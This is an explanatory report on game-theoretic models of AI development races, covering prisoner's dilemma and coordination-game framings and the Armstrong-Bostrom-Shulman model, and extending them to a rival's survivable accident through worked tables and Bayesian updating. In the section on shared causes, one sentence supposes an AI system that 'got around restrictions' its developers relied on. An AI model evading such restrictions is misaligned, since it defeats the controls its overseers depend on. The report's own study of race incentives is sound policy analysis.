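# AI race models and how a rival's accident changes incentives to slow down

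## What a race model is and what a rival's accident changes in it

An AI race model is a mathematical description of developers, either companies or states, who compete to build an advanced AI first and can each go faster by taking less care. Economists have modelled research races since about 1980, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out that research in those models does not endanger everyone at once. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) included such a danger in a short model of AI development, and later writers have built on it or argued with it.

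Race models bear on whether AI companies will slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The heads of several other American AI firms soon voiced support. According to Fudenberg and Koh, one obstacle is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if the firm slows down. An accident at the rival complicates that reasoning because it is evidence that the technology is dangerous and may also leave the rival further behind.

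### What goes into the model

A race model has players, usually two, each with a capability, which is a single number that stands for its computing power, talent and research progress. The leader is the player with the greater capability at a given moment, and the laggard is the one behind it. The lead, Δ, is the difference in capability between the leader and the next competitor.

Each player then chooses between speed and safety. Fudenberg and Koh let a firm pick any speed from zero (a pause) to one (an outright race) and change it at any time. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow only two options because they think governments decide that way. A state either pauses and runs no risk, or races and accepts a 15 percent chance of disaster if it wins.

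Roussel and colleagues set the prize for finishing first at 1. The loser's payoff depends on enmity, e, which measures how bad a rival's safe victory is for a competitor. At e = 0 the loser does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

The last part of a race model is the disaster, which has a probability and a cost. The cost of disaster, C, measures how bad a disaster is for a competitor relative to the value of winning. A C of 1 means that a disaster is as bad as winning is good, and Roussel and colleagues allow higher values because a state could lose far more from extinction than it would gain from winning. Models that play out over time use a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this rate depends on how far the most advanced firm is ahead of a safety threshold,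 which moves forward at its own steady pace.

### One set of choices, two different games

Solving a model means finding its Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Every player may still dislike the outcome.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, gives a model simple enough to illustrate with made-up numbers. Developers A and B can each race or pause. Pausing means working more slowly and carefully, so one of them still reaches artificial general intelligence. Finishing first is worth 1 and finishing second 0.2. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one races, it finishes first 80 percent of the time. Racing by either developer also brings an expected loss that both bear. Suppose racing carries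 a 10 percent chance of a disaster with a loss of C = 1, so the expected loss is 0.1.

| Expected cost 0.1 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A 0.60, B 0.60 | A 0.26, B 0.74 |
| **A races** | A 0.74, B 0.26 | A 0.50, B 0.50 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B doesn't race, A gets 0.74 by racing instead of 0.60, and if B races, A gets 0.50 instead of 0.26. The same is true for B, so both race and get 0.50 each, when they could have had 0.60 each if neither had raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual racing is its only Nash equilibrium.

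Now let both developers come to believe that the chance of disaster is 40 percent.

| Expected cost 0.4 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A 0.60, B 0.60 | A −0.04, B 0.44 |
| **A races** | A 0.44, B −0.04 | A 0.20, B 0.20 |

A developer no longer gains by racing against a paused rival, but it still gains by racing against a rival that races. There are now two Nash equilibria, one in which both pause and one in which both race, and both developers prefer the pause. This is a coordination game, also called a "trust dilemma" or "stag hunt". The obstacle to a pause is each developer's doubt that the other will pause too. The game becomes a coordination game when the expected loss from racing exceeds the gain from racing alone. Here that gain is 0.24, which is the extra 0.3 chance of winning times the 0.8 difference in value between first and second place.

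Researchers disagree about which table fits AI. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence between states is a coordination game, because it risks war and loss of control even for the winner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, racing together 2 and holding back alone 0. They then lower the value of racing together to 1, because the risks are severe, and the value of racing alone to 3, because they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser. Only the second change affects the equilibrium, because a state that still values racing alone at 4 will keep racing even if it comes to fear a mutual race more.

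*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely disaster must be for the race to become a coordination game. In the notation used here, the probability must exceed 1/(1 + C), where C is how bad a disaster is relative to how good winning is. The threshold is 10 percent if a disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The formula doesn't include how bad losing is, because in the post's model a rival that pauses never builds the system. In the RAND model someone always builds it, so the threshold also depends on the gap between first and second place.

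### When the rival has an accident

Suppose A leads B, and an AI system that B is testing knocks out a regional power grid for two days. B's government orders B to stop work for four months. This is a survivable accident, meaning one that does serious harm but after which the race can continue. A setback is the capability or time that a competitor loses through its own accident, so B's setback is four months.

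A is building something similar, so B's accident may make A think worse of its own prospects. Perceived risk is a competitor's belief about how likely a disaster is if it continues and how bad it would be. The risk effect is the change in a competitor's behaviour because a rival's accident raised its perceived risk. The accident also increased Δ, the distance between the competitors. The lead effect is the change in behaviour caused by the change in Δ. It applies to both A and B, and its direction is much less obvious. A can be more cautious than before, but it may also see a chance to finish the race, and B may take more risks to catch up.

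A may also change its opinion of how careful B is. If A decides that B was just sloppy, it learns little from the accident about its own work, and the risk effect shrinks. But a victory by B now looks more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) notes that an actor may deploy a risky technology early partly to keep its rival from cutting corners. This is a case of preemption, which means acting early only to stop a rival from acting first.

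A does not always conclude that B has fallen back. If B's system blacks out a power grid, A learns that B has built something capable of it, which A may not have known. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) examines a similar problem. A laboratory can warn others about a dangerous capability only after seeing evidence of one, so the warning also reveals its progress and may lead a competitor to invest sooner. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart in the race, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close.

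If A, the leader, blacks out the grid instead, B still learns that the technology is dangerous, so the risk effect on B points towards caution as before. But the distance between them changes in the opposite direction. A's lead shrinks or B overtakes A, so B, which had little hope of winning, now has a good chance.

### Before and after

None of the main models contains an accident of this kind. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, every team gets a payoff of zero after a disaster, and the model ends there. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a disaster "also ends the game". An attempt to use the technology can also fail without a disaster, and play then continues, but the failure harms nobody and does not set back the player who made the attempt. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently wipes out both firms' profits. Abraham and colleagues say they left out minor accidents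 and the public backlash that might stall development afterwards. The disaster that ends the race need not be extinction. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) observe in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that the model of Armstrong and colleagues also fits a catastrophe from which society recovers, provided that every firm loses the prize, for instance because a complete ban follows.

A survivable accident therefore has to be introduced from outside the model, using comparative statics, which compares the equilibrium before and after an input changes. The following example uses the formulas of Roussel and colleagues. Two states are racing, losing is worth nothing to either, and there is fairly little uncertainty about what it takes to build the technology. Racing against a paused rival is worth 0.15 on the model's scale of capability. The chance of disaster is fixed, so a higher C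 represents a graver view of the danger. The table gives the Nash equilibria.

| Lead Δ | C = 2 | C = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Both pause, or both race | Both pause, or both race |
| 0.10 | Both race | Both pause, or both race |
| 0.20 | Leader pauses, laggard races | Leader pauses, laggard races |

An accident at the laggard moves the pair down the table, and an accident at the leader moves it up, at least until the two change places. Any rise in perceived risk moves the pair to the right. Suppose the pair starts at the top left, where a joint pause is possible. If an accident at the laggard widens the lead to 0.10 and perceived risk stays the same, the joint pause is no longer stable, because the laggard now has to race to have a fair chance and the leader cannot safely ignore it. If C also rises to 3, the joint pause is possible again. With a lead of 0.20, the leader pauses even though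 the laggard races. The lead effect can therefore reverse as the lead grows, so knowing that a rival had an accident is not enough to predict its direction.

The method has weaknesses. The analyst decides how far C and Δ move, and the model does not determine how much A should learn from a blackout. Players in the "before" version do not expect accidents, so they do not prepare for them. When there are two equilibria, the comparison does not show which one the developers will reach, even though a frightening accident might affect them mostly by convincing each that the other is about to stop.

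### Who bears the harm

The examples so far involve shared harm, where a disaster hurts both developers, whichever of them caused it. Private harm, such as a lawsuit or a wrecked laboratory, falls only on the developer that caused the disaster.

The difference determines how much fear of a disaster can restrain either side. In the right-hand column of each table, where B races, A gets 0.26 from pausing and 0.50 from racing when the expected cost is 0.1, and −0.04 and 0.20 when it is 0.4. Racing is better by 0.24 both times, because A suffers from the disaster whether or not it raced. No shared cost is large enough to make A pause if it is sure its rival will race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the cancellation effect and contrasts it with the RAND result. Abraham and colleagues describe countries that can still choose restraint together,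 whereas Tan describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate.

Private harm does not cancel out when A compares racing with pausing. Suppose the cost falls only on a developer that races and finishes first. If B races, A would bear that cost half the time by racing and never by pausing, so A would pause once the expected cost exceeded 0.48. Tan therefore proposes making developers privately liable for unsafe deployment.

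The cancellation also depends on A being unable to reduce the danger by itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the harm is also shared, but only the most advanced firm's capability creates it. A leader that pauses lowers the hazard rate for both firms, so the size of the danger affects its choice.

How A should respond to B's accident depends on the kind of harm it revealed. If the accident shows that racing ruins the racer, A has reason to slow down whatever B does next. If it shows a danger to everyone, A's response depends far more on whether it expects B to slow down too, and on whether its own pause would make anyone safer. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies a race in which the harm falls only on the racer. In its two-player game, unsafe development moves a player 1.5 steps a round instead of 1, and the winner risks a setback that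 depends on how often it chose the unsafe option. The players' behaviour is therefore a weak guide to races in which everyone would suffer.

There are four kinds of evidence about the two effects. Formal models can show which values of C, e and Δ make a pause stable, but the modeller chooses the players' beliefs. Experiments and simulation games show what people do when an organiser sets the rules and the stakes are low. In aviation, drug development and the space race, real competitors watched a rival fail with money and lives at stake, but the prizes were different from those in AI and much of the harm was private. The most direct evidence is how AI developers and governments acted after other developers' accidents. It is also the hardest to interpret, because new models, commercial pressure and politics were changing their incentives at the same time.

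## The "racing to the precipice" model with a rival's accident added

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team knows its position in the race, the leader's level of safety depends on its lead and the enmity between the teams. A rival's accident can change the lead directly, and if it makes teams see disaster as worse, that has an effect like reducing enmity. The model therefore gives a simple way to quantify the lead effect and the risk effect.

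### The rules of the race

Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works as intended with probability s, using the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

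A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a working AI, where e is the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 0.8, a rival's success is worth 0.2.

The maximum μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping all its precautions. If μ is 10, doing so will seldom change who wins. If μ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest if the weak team takes no precautions and the strong one takes them all.

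In the "racing to the precipice" model, only the winner's safety matters, so a team that is behind cannot cause an accident during the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues have a more general version in which the loser's tests can also add to the danger. When those tests do add danger, teams take less care in total, because each team bears all of the lost speed from its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

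### How the lead determines the leader's safety

Suppose two teams, A and B, know each other's capabilities, and A leads by Δ. A's expected payoff from winning equals its safety level, so A wants to be as safe as it can be without losing the race.

If A chooses s, B can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. B's AI then works with a probability of about s − Δ, and that is also B's expected payoff. If B stays behind, A's AI works with probability s, and B gets (1 − e)s. B is indifferent between the two when

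s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e.

This is the highest safety level at which B does not try to overtake A. If Δ is at least as large as e, A can choose complete safety and still win.

With e = 0.8 and Δ = 0.2, A chooses s = 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. If A chose 0.4 instead, B could win with a safety level just under 0.2, for a payoff of about the same size. B would get only 0.08 by staying behind, so it would overtake. When A chooses 0.25, B gets 0.05 by staying behind and slightly less by overtaking.

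If B overtakes A, it gains e in every case where A's AI would have worked, or es on average, so B gains more from overtaking when A is more careful. B weighs this gain against a higher chance of disaster. To overtake A, B has to be less careful than A by at least Δ, which raises the chance of disaster by at least the same amount.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also give the laggard's safety level, which is 1 − e times the leader's. In the example, B chooses 0.05. Its score then equals A's, and it loses only because the leader wins ties in the model. B has to be this close behind, because A would otherwise take more precautions. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a student draft that borrows the 2013 race, states the tie rule explicitly.

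Δ/e is only the safest of several equilibria. B could choose even less safety than 0.05, and A would then have to lower its own safety, to 0.2 if B took no precautions. But with so little safety, B would rather lose than win. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the race, so that the higher score makes victory more likely but not certain, and find a single equilibrium. As the luck shrinks to zero, the leader's safety in that equilibrium approaches Δ/e.

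### When teams know less

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for two other cases. In one, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They argue that this resembles real AI research, where organisations know their resources but not how hard the problem is. In this case, each team has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. The cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss equal to the cut divided by n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1.

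In the other case, each team knows only its own capability, x. It chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risks, but the strongest team still wins.

The following table applies the formulas for the average chance of disaster to two teams with an enmity of 0.8.

| What the teams know | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 38% | 0% |
| Only their own | 63% | 27% |
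| All capabilities | 59% | 35% |

In both columns, the race is safest when teams know no capabilities, not even their own, because a team that does not know whether it is ahead or behind has little reason to think that cutting one more corner will decide the race. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know all capabilities or only their own depends on μ. When teams know only their own, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak. This quickly becomes rare as μ grows. When teams know all capabilities, the winner can be dangerous whenever the top two teams are close in capability, whatever their level. With maximum enmity, publishing capabilities never makes the race safer than keeping them private.

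The result also depends on how reliably the team with the higher score wins, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness (m). At m = 10, a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins 73 percent of the time. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In an example with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, it becomes more dangerous at m = 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. A race in which teams don't know even their own capability is always at least as safe as one in which each team knows only its own.

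### Adding an accident at the laggard

The following extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model is original to this report. It again uses comparative statics. Both teams know all capabilities, e is 0.8, and A starts with a lead of 0.2.

Suppose B has an accident and its setback doubles A's lead to 0.4. A's safety then rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Safety rises by more than the lead does because losing to a more careful A is less bad for B. If B's setback is 0.6 or more, A's lead is at least 0.8 and A can choose complete safety.

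The accident may also make a disaster look worse. Let d be the increase in C, the cost of disaster, so that each team now values a disaster at −d instead of 0. The range from the worst outcome to the best grows from 1 to 1 + d, while the difference between winning and losing is still e. Compared with the whole range, enmity has shrunk to e/(1 + d), and the leader's safety becomes

s = Δ(1 + d)/e.

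If d is 0.5, enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.53. Together with the doubled lead, this brings A's safety to 0.75. The table also includes accidents at A, the leader.

| Event | Lead Δ | Increase in cost d | Leader's safety s | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | 75% |
| B's accident doubles the lead | 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Disaster looks worse, same lead | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
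| B's accident does both | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 25% |
| A's accident halves the lead | 0.1 | 0 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| A's accident halves the lead and disaster looks worse | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 81% |
| A's accident leaves the teams level | 0 | Any | 0 | 100% |

The direction of the risk effect agrees with a general result of Emery-Xu and colleagues, who find that expected safety rises or stays the same as the average loss from a disaster increases.

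A's safety depends on what would tempt B to overtake, so only B's view of disaster enters the formula. If B's accident frightens A but not B, A still chooses Δ/e. A would like to be safer, but B would then win with even fewer precautions than A. In this model, a leader cannot act on what it learns from a laggard's accident unless the laggard has learned it too. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, similarly find that a democracy takes less care when its rival is an autocracy than when it is another democracy.

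A's own fear would matter if A could bind itself in advance. Suppose A irrevocably commits to complete safety at the original lead of 0.2. B then wins with a safety level of almost 0.8, because it no longer has to sacrifice as much safety to stay ahead. The chance of disaster falls from 75 percent to about 20 percent, but A has given up the race. Once d exceeds about 0.16 for A, A prefers this to winning with a safety level of 0.25. Without a binding commitment, this outcome would not hold, since A could win by taking slightly fewer precautions.

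### When the technology looks less likely to work

An accident may instead convince everyone that success is less likely than they thought. Suppose a team with safety s now succeeds with probability 0.8s instead of s. B gets 0.8(s − Δ) by overtaking and 0.8(1 − e)s by staying behind. The 0.8 cancels when B compares the two, so A's safety is still Δ/e. The teams take no more care than before, even though they know the technology is more dangerous. With the original lead, A's safety stays at 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises from 75 to 80 percent.

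Bova and colleagues found the same algebra when they studied a promise by AI firms to donate part of any enormous profits. To the extent that the promise lowers the value of winning and losing by the same proportion, it has no effect on safety. But narrowing the gap between the two lowers the effective enmity, so the leader takes more care.

If a disaster would do more harm, the extra risk of overtaking becomes worse for B but victory becomes no more attractive, so the added harm does not cancel out. This differs from Tan's preemption game, in which shared harm from a disaster does cancel out.

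The cancellation also requires the chance of success to fall by the same proportion at every safety level. The teams might instead learn from an accident that half-measures protect less than they believed. Suppose the chance of success is really s², so that a team with a safety level of 0.5 succeeds only a quarter of the time. B's indifference condition becomes (s − Δ)² = (1 − e)s². At the original lead, A raises its safety level from 0.25 to 0.36, but a disaster is still more likely than the teams had believed, because A's chance of success is now 13 percent rather than the 25 percent they had assumed.

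### When the leader has the accident

If A has the accident, its lead shrinks, so it takes fewer precautions. A setback of 0.1 halves the lead and cuts A's safety to 0.125. At a setback of 0.2, the teams are level. Each can then win by being slightly less careful than the other, so both keep cutting precautions until neither takes any, and disaster is certain in the model.

The most dangerous setback is one that exactly erases A's lead, and a larger one is less dangerous. If A loses 0.3, B leads by 0.1 and chooses a safety level of 0.125. If A loses 0.4, B leads by 0.2 and safety returns to 0.25, with the teams' positions reversed.

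A's accident can offset some of this by making B, the team whose view now counts, more afraid of disaster. But if the lead has halved, d has to reach 1 to restore A's original level of safety, so B must see a disaster as worse than before by the full value of winning. If the teams are tied, no value of d helps, because overtaking adds almost nothing to the risk.

Disaster is certain at a tie because the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues' version includes luck, so a small cut in safety only slightly improves a team's chances. Solving their equations for two level teams gives s = 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1. With m = 10 and e = 0.8, both teams choose a safety level of 0.25. This is still a bad outcome, but a leader's accident is much less catastrophic with luck included.

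### More than two teams

With several teams, the leader only has to deter the team in second place. Teams further back would have to add more risk to overtake the leader, so they are less tempted to try.

The leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-place team, which limits how much one accident can improve safety. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.75. An accident at the third team changes nothing. If an accident lowers the second team's capability by 0.2, to 0.6, the third team moves into second place. The leader's lead then grows only from 0.2 to 0.25, and its safety rises from 0.25 to 0.31, rather than to the 0.5 it would reach without the third team. The third team may also be less frightened than the team that had the accident, and can then limit how careful the leader is.

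The number of teams matters before anyone knows their capabilities, because the top two are usually closer together in a larger field, with an average gap of μ/(n + 1). With public capabilities, μ = 2 and e = 0.8, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 35 to 60 percent. If teams know only their own capabilities, extra teams can make the race safer when μ is high, because a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, use a different model and reach the more usual conclusion that more competitors make the race more dangerous. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms moves resources towards speed.

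### Why the leader never presses ahead

In the 2013 model, a longer lead never makes the leader less careful. Winning is worth 1 whenever it happens, so the leader gains nothing by finishing sooner than it must, and it uses any lead it does not need for winning to increase safety. The lead effect of a laggard's accident therefore always favours caution.

That conclusion follows from the payoffs, and other models make speed valuable in itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn more as their capability grows. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), laboratories gain from arriving earlier as well as from winning. Currie keeps the rules of the 2013 race but lets AI use raise economic growth. With the parameter values he chose, a leader that nobody can catch still accepts about a one-in-three chance of catastrophe for the sake of growth.

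Two of the outcomes Roussel and colleagues find, both states pausing and both states racing, also occur in the 2013 model. The coordination game and the outcome where the leader pauses while the laggard races are new. They appear because a state can only pause or race, with no safety level in between, and because a disaster can be much worse than losing.

### What an accident inquiry would change

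An inquiry into B's accident may reveal publicly how capable each team's systems are. In the model, each team would then know every team's capability instead of only its own.

Suppose A has a capability of 1 and knows nothing about B's. With two teams and an enmity of 0.8, A chooses a safety level of 1/1.8, or 0.56. If an inquiry then reveals that B is at 0.8, A cuts its safety level to 0.25 because its rival is close. Even if the accident has pushed B back to 0.6, A chooses only 0.5, slightly less than before the inquiry. The inquiry makes A more careful only if it reveals a lead of more than 0.44. A real inquiry might reveal B's capability but not A's, a case that Armstrong and colleagues do not solve.

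Averaged over all possible capabilities, publication lowers the chance of disaster from 63 to 59 percent when μ is 1 and raises it from 27 to 35 percent when μ is 2. Publication becomes more attractive when luck matters more in the race, when a laggard wrongly believes the race is close, or when a team wrongly believes it is far behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of long-range missiles in the late 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. When it learned in 1961 that the estimate was wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

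Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when μ and enmity are low, and to keep it private when either is high. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need. An inquiry could avoid part of this trade-off by publishing the cause of the accident and the harm it did while withholding the capabilities of both teams. Every team could then revise its view of disaster without learning how close its rivals are, as long as investigators can explain what went wrong without describing what the system could do.

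## What one developer can learn from another's accident

A rival's accident is strong evidence that a technology is dangerous only if the accident would have been unlikely with a safe technology. A careless rival is likely to have an accident even with a safe technology, so an observer learns little from it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the amount by which each accident should change the observer's estimate of the danger.

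### How far a belief should move

Suppose the technology is either dangerous or manageable. If it is dangerous, any developer has a 20 percent chance of a serious accident each year, whatever precautions it takes. If it is manageable, a careful developer has a 2 percent chance and a careless one 20 percent. A is careful, and before B's accident it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the technology is dangerous.

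Suppose B has an accident and A knows that B is careful. The chance that the technology is dangerous and B has an accident is 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06. The chance that the technology is manageable and B has an accident is 0.7 × 0.02, or 0.014. The first figure is 81 percent of the total, so A should raise its estimate of the chance that the technology is dangerous from 30 percent to 81 percent. If A knows that B is careless, the accident was equally likely whether the technology is dangerous or manageable, so A's estimate stays at 30 percent.

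| What A knows | Chance that the technology is dangerous | A's own chance of an accident next year |
|---|---|---|
| Before B's accident | 30% | 7% |
| B had an accident and is careful | 81% | 17% |
| B had an accident and had an even chance of being careless | 44% | 10% |
| B had an accident and is careless | 30% | 7% |

In the third row, A also raises its estimate that B is careless from 50 to 73 percent. An inquiry into B's practices would then be valuable. It has a 73 percent chance of finding B careless, which would return A's risk estimate to 30 percent. Finding B careful would raise that estimate to 81 percent. A should therefore expect good news, but the less likely finding would change its estimate much more.

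A's higher risk is a reason to stop work but not to add precautions. Precautions lower A's yearly risk by 18 percentage points if the technology is manageable and by nothing if it is dangerous. As A's belief that the technology is dangerous rises from 30 to 81 percent, the expected benefit of precautions falls from 12.6 points to 3.4. This result depends on the assumption that precautions do nothing against a dangerous technology. If they did help, an accident could make them more valuable.

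A year without an accident is much weaker evidence than an accident. If B is careful and has no accident for a year, A's belief falls only from 30 to 26 percent. It would take more than 11 such years to cancel out one accident.

### Shared causes and separate ones

The example assumes that a dangerous technology is dangerous for everyone. But a real accident can have a cause that applies to only one developer. If an inquiry finds that B's engineers left a test system connected to the power grid by mistake, A has little to learn. But if the system got around restrictions that A also relies on, A has the same problem.

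When the cause is unknown, accidents at two different rivals raise A's belief more than two accidents at the same rival. Suppose A thinks each rival has an independent 50 percent chance of being careless. If B has an accident in each of two years, A's belief rises to 44 percent after the first and only to 46 percent after the second, because the second accident mostly confirms that B is careless. If B and another rival each have an accident in the same year, A's belief rises to 59 percent.

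Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition* that AI developers use increasingly similar methods and adapt many systems from a few underlying models, so a flaw in one system may be present in others. They therefore assume that if one firm's system is unsafe, its rival's is more likely to be unsafe too.

### Letting others go first

If developers can learn from each other's failures, each has a reason to let the others take the risk. Economists study this problem as strategic experimentation. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) applies it to learning from failures. Each player divides its effort between a safe technology with a known cost and a risky one with an unknown failure rate. The risky technology is either good for everyone or bad for everyone, and all players see each other's choices and failures. The paper's example is Airbus, which went back to nickel-cadmium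 batteries for its A350 after investigators suspected lithium-ion batteries of causing fires in a series of incidents on Boeing's 787.

After a failure, the players revise their beliefs exactly as A does when it knows that B is careful. Between failures they slowly become more confident, and this happens faster when more of them use the risky technology.

Keller and Rady illustrate the model with a risky technology that never fails if good and fails on average once per period if bad. Each failure costs 8, and the safe alternative costs 2 per period. Their formulas give the following choices, assuming the two separate developers follow the same strategy.

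| Chance that the technology is bad | One developer alone | Two developers deciding separately | Two developers deciding jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Full use | Full use | Full use |
| 33–40% | Full use | Partial use | Full use |
| 40–46% | No use | Partial use | Full use |
| 46–50% | No use | No use | Full use |
| Above 50% | No use | No use | No use |

The second row shows free-riding. A developer on its own would use the risky technology fully, but when there are two, each holds back in the hope of learning from the other. When the chance is just under 40 percent, each puts only 29 percent of its effort into the technology, so the two together experiment less than one would alone.

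The third row shows what economists call the encouragement effect. A developer that would have stopped if it were alone now continues a little, because if nothing goes wrong, the other developer becomes more confident and experiments more, which produces information for both. This effect depends on players being impatient. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019), which studies players who do not care when their payoffs arrive, finds free-riding but no encouragement effect. Those players also experiment less when they get more information from outside sources, which suggests that a public testing programme could partly replace the developers' own tests.

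A player that waits can end up worse off than one that goes first, as happens in one of Keller and Rady's equilibria. There, one player tries the technology while doubts are greatest and the other waits. If nothing fails, they swap roles, and the player that waited does the experimenting from then on.

The model has no prize for finishing first, and each player bears the losses from its own failures. In an AI race, a developer that waits for information also falls behind, so the model probably overstates how much developers will hold back.

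### Why the leader learns less

A follower can watch what happens to the leader's systems before it builds anything as capable, but the leader has no such warning. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes state hazard from step hazard, which helps explain the difference. State hazard comes from models that already exist and adds up for as long as they are in use. Step hazard comes from training a model more capable than any before it, because nobody knows how it will behave. A follower's accident gives the leader evidence about state hazard, since the leader probably already has systems that capable, but much less evidence about the step hazard of its next model.

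The leader may also have a good safety record with similar systems. If A is careful and has run systems like B's for three years without an accident, it starts with a 19 percent probability that they are dangerous, instead of 30 percent. But an accident at a careful B still raises that probability to 70 percent, so A's record is not a good reason to dismiss the accident. If danger rises with capability, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes, a failure in a weaker system is also a warning about stronger ones built in the same way.

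With nobody ahead of it, the leader can learn by taking the next step or by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models this choice for a single developer. Scaling up a technology produces information but is irreversible, while waiting delays the benefits but lets the developer stay at a safer level if bad news arrives. Some side effects appear only with time, however fast the developer scales up. In a race, a leader that waits can also learn from laggards as they approach its level, but it gives up part of its lead.

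Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. If people can discover harms only through real use, the need to learn favours faster adoption, especially when adoption can be reversed. The disagreement is largely about reversibility. A company can withdraw a faulty product and learn from the failure, but these steps don't help with an accident that can't be undone.

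### Learning and racing in the same model

Choi and colleagues model two firms that each have a motive to deploy an AI system first and a motive to wait. A firm that deploys before its rival gets a larger share of the market, and everyone learns whether its system is safe. An unsafe system can cause a catastrophe, but the firm can then withdraw it and the game continues, so the catastrophe is close to a survivable accident. A firm that waits can run its own imperfect tests and also see what happened to its rival.

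Choi and colleagues compare the firms' choices with those that would maximise their joint profit. When the chance that a system is unsafe is fairly low, competition can push firms to deploy too early. When the chance is higher, too few firms deploy, because each would like the other to go first. When it is high enough, neither deploys, whether they compete or cooperate. News of an accident elsewhere could therefore lead racing firms to wait for each other to deploy first, or stop deployment altogether, depending on how much it raised their estimate of the chance that the system is unsafe.

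The more similar two developers' systems are, the more each can learn from the other's experience, which is a reason to wait. But similarity also makes it more likely that both systems are safe, and a head start is worth most against a rival that will be able to compete later. Choi and colleagues find that greater similarity makes premature deployment more likely overall, so evidence that two developers share weaknesses does not guarantee that they will slow down.

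If firms learn more from their own tests than from a rival's deployment, each has more reason to deploy early when the other does. Both may then deploy early because each expects the other to, even though there is another equilibrium in which both wait.

### What an accident reveals about position

An accident can also show how advanced a developer is, and for its rivals this may outweigh the evidence of danger. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* gives a numerical example in which a laboratory has a 20 percent chance of finding evidence of a dangerous capability. The laboratory is advanced in 70 percent of cases where it finds such evidence and in 10 percent of cases where it doesn't. A rival that has heard nothing therefore puts the chance that the laboratory is advanced at 22 percent. It expects to gain 2.2 and lose 3.6 by speeding up, so it keeps to its planned pace.

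Now suppose the rival learns that the danger is real. Its expected loss from speeding up rises to 6, but the chance that the laboratory is advanced rises to 70 percent, and the expected gain rises to 7. Because the expected gain is larger than the expected loss, the rival speeds up even though it has learned that the technology is more dangerous than it thought.

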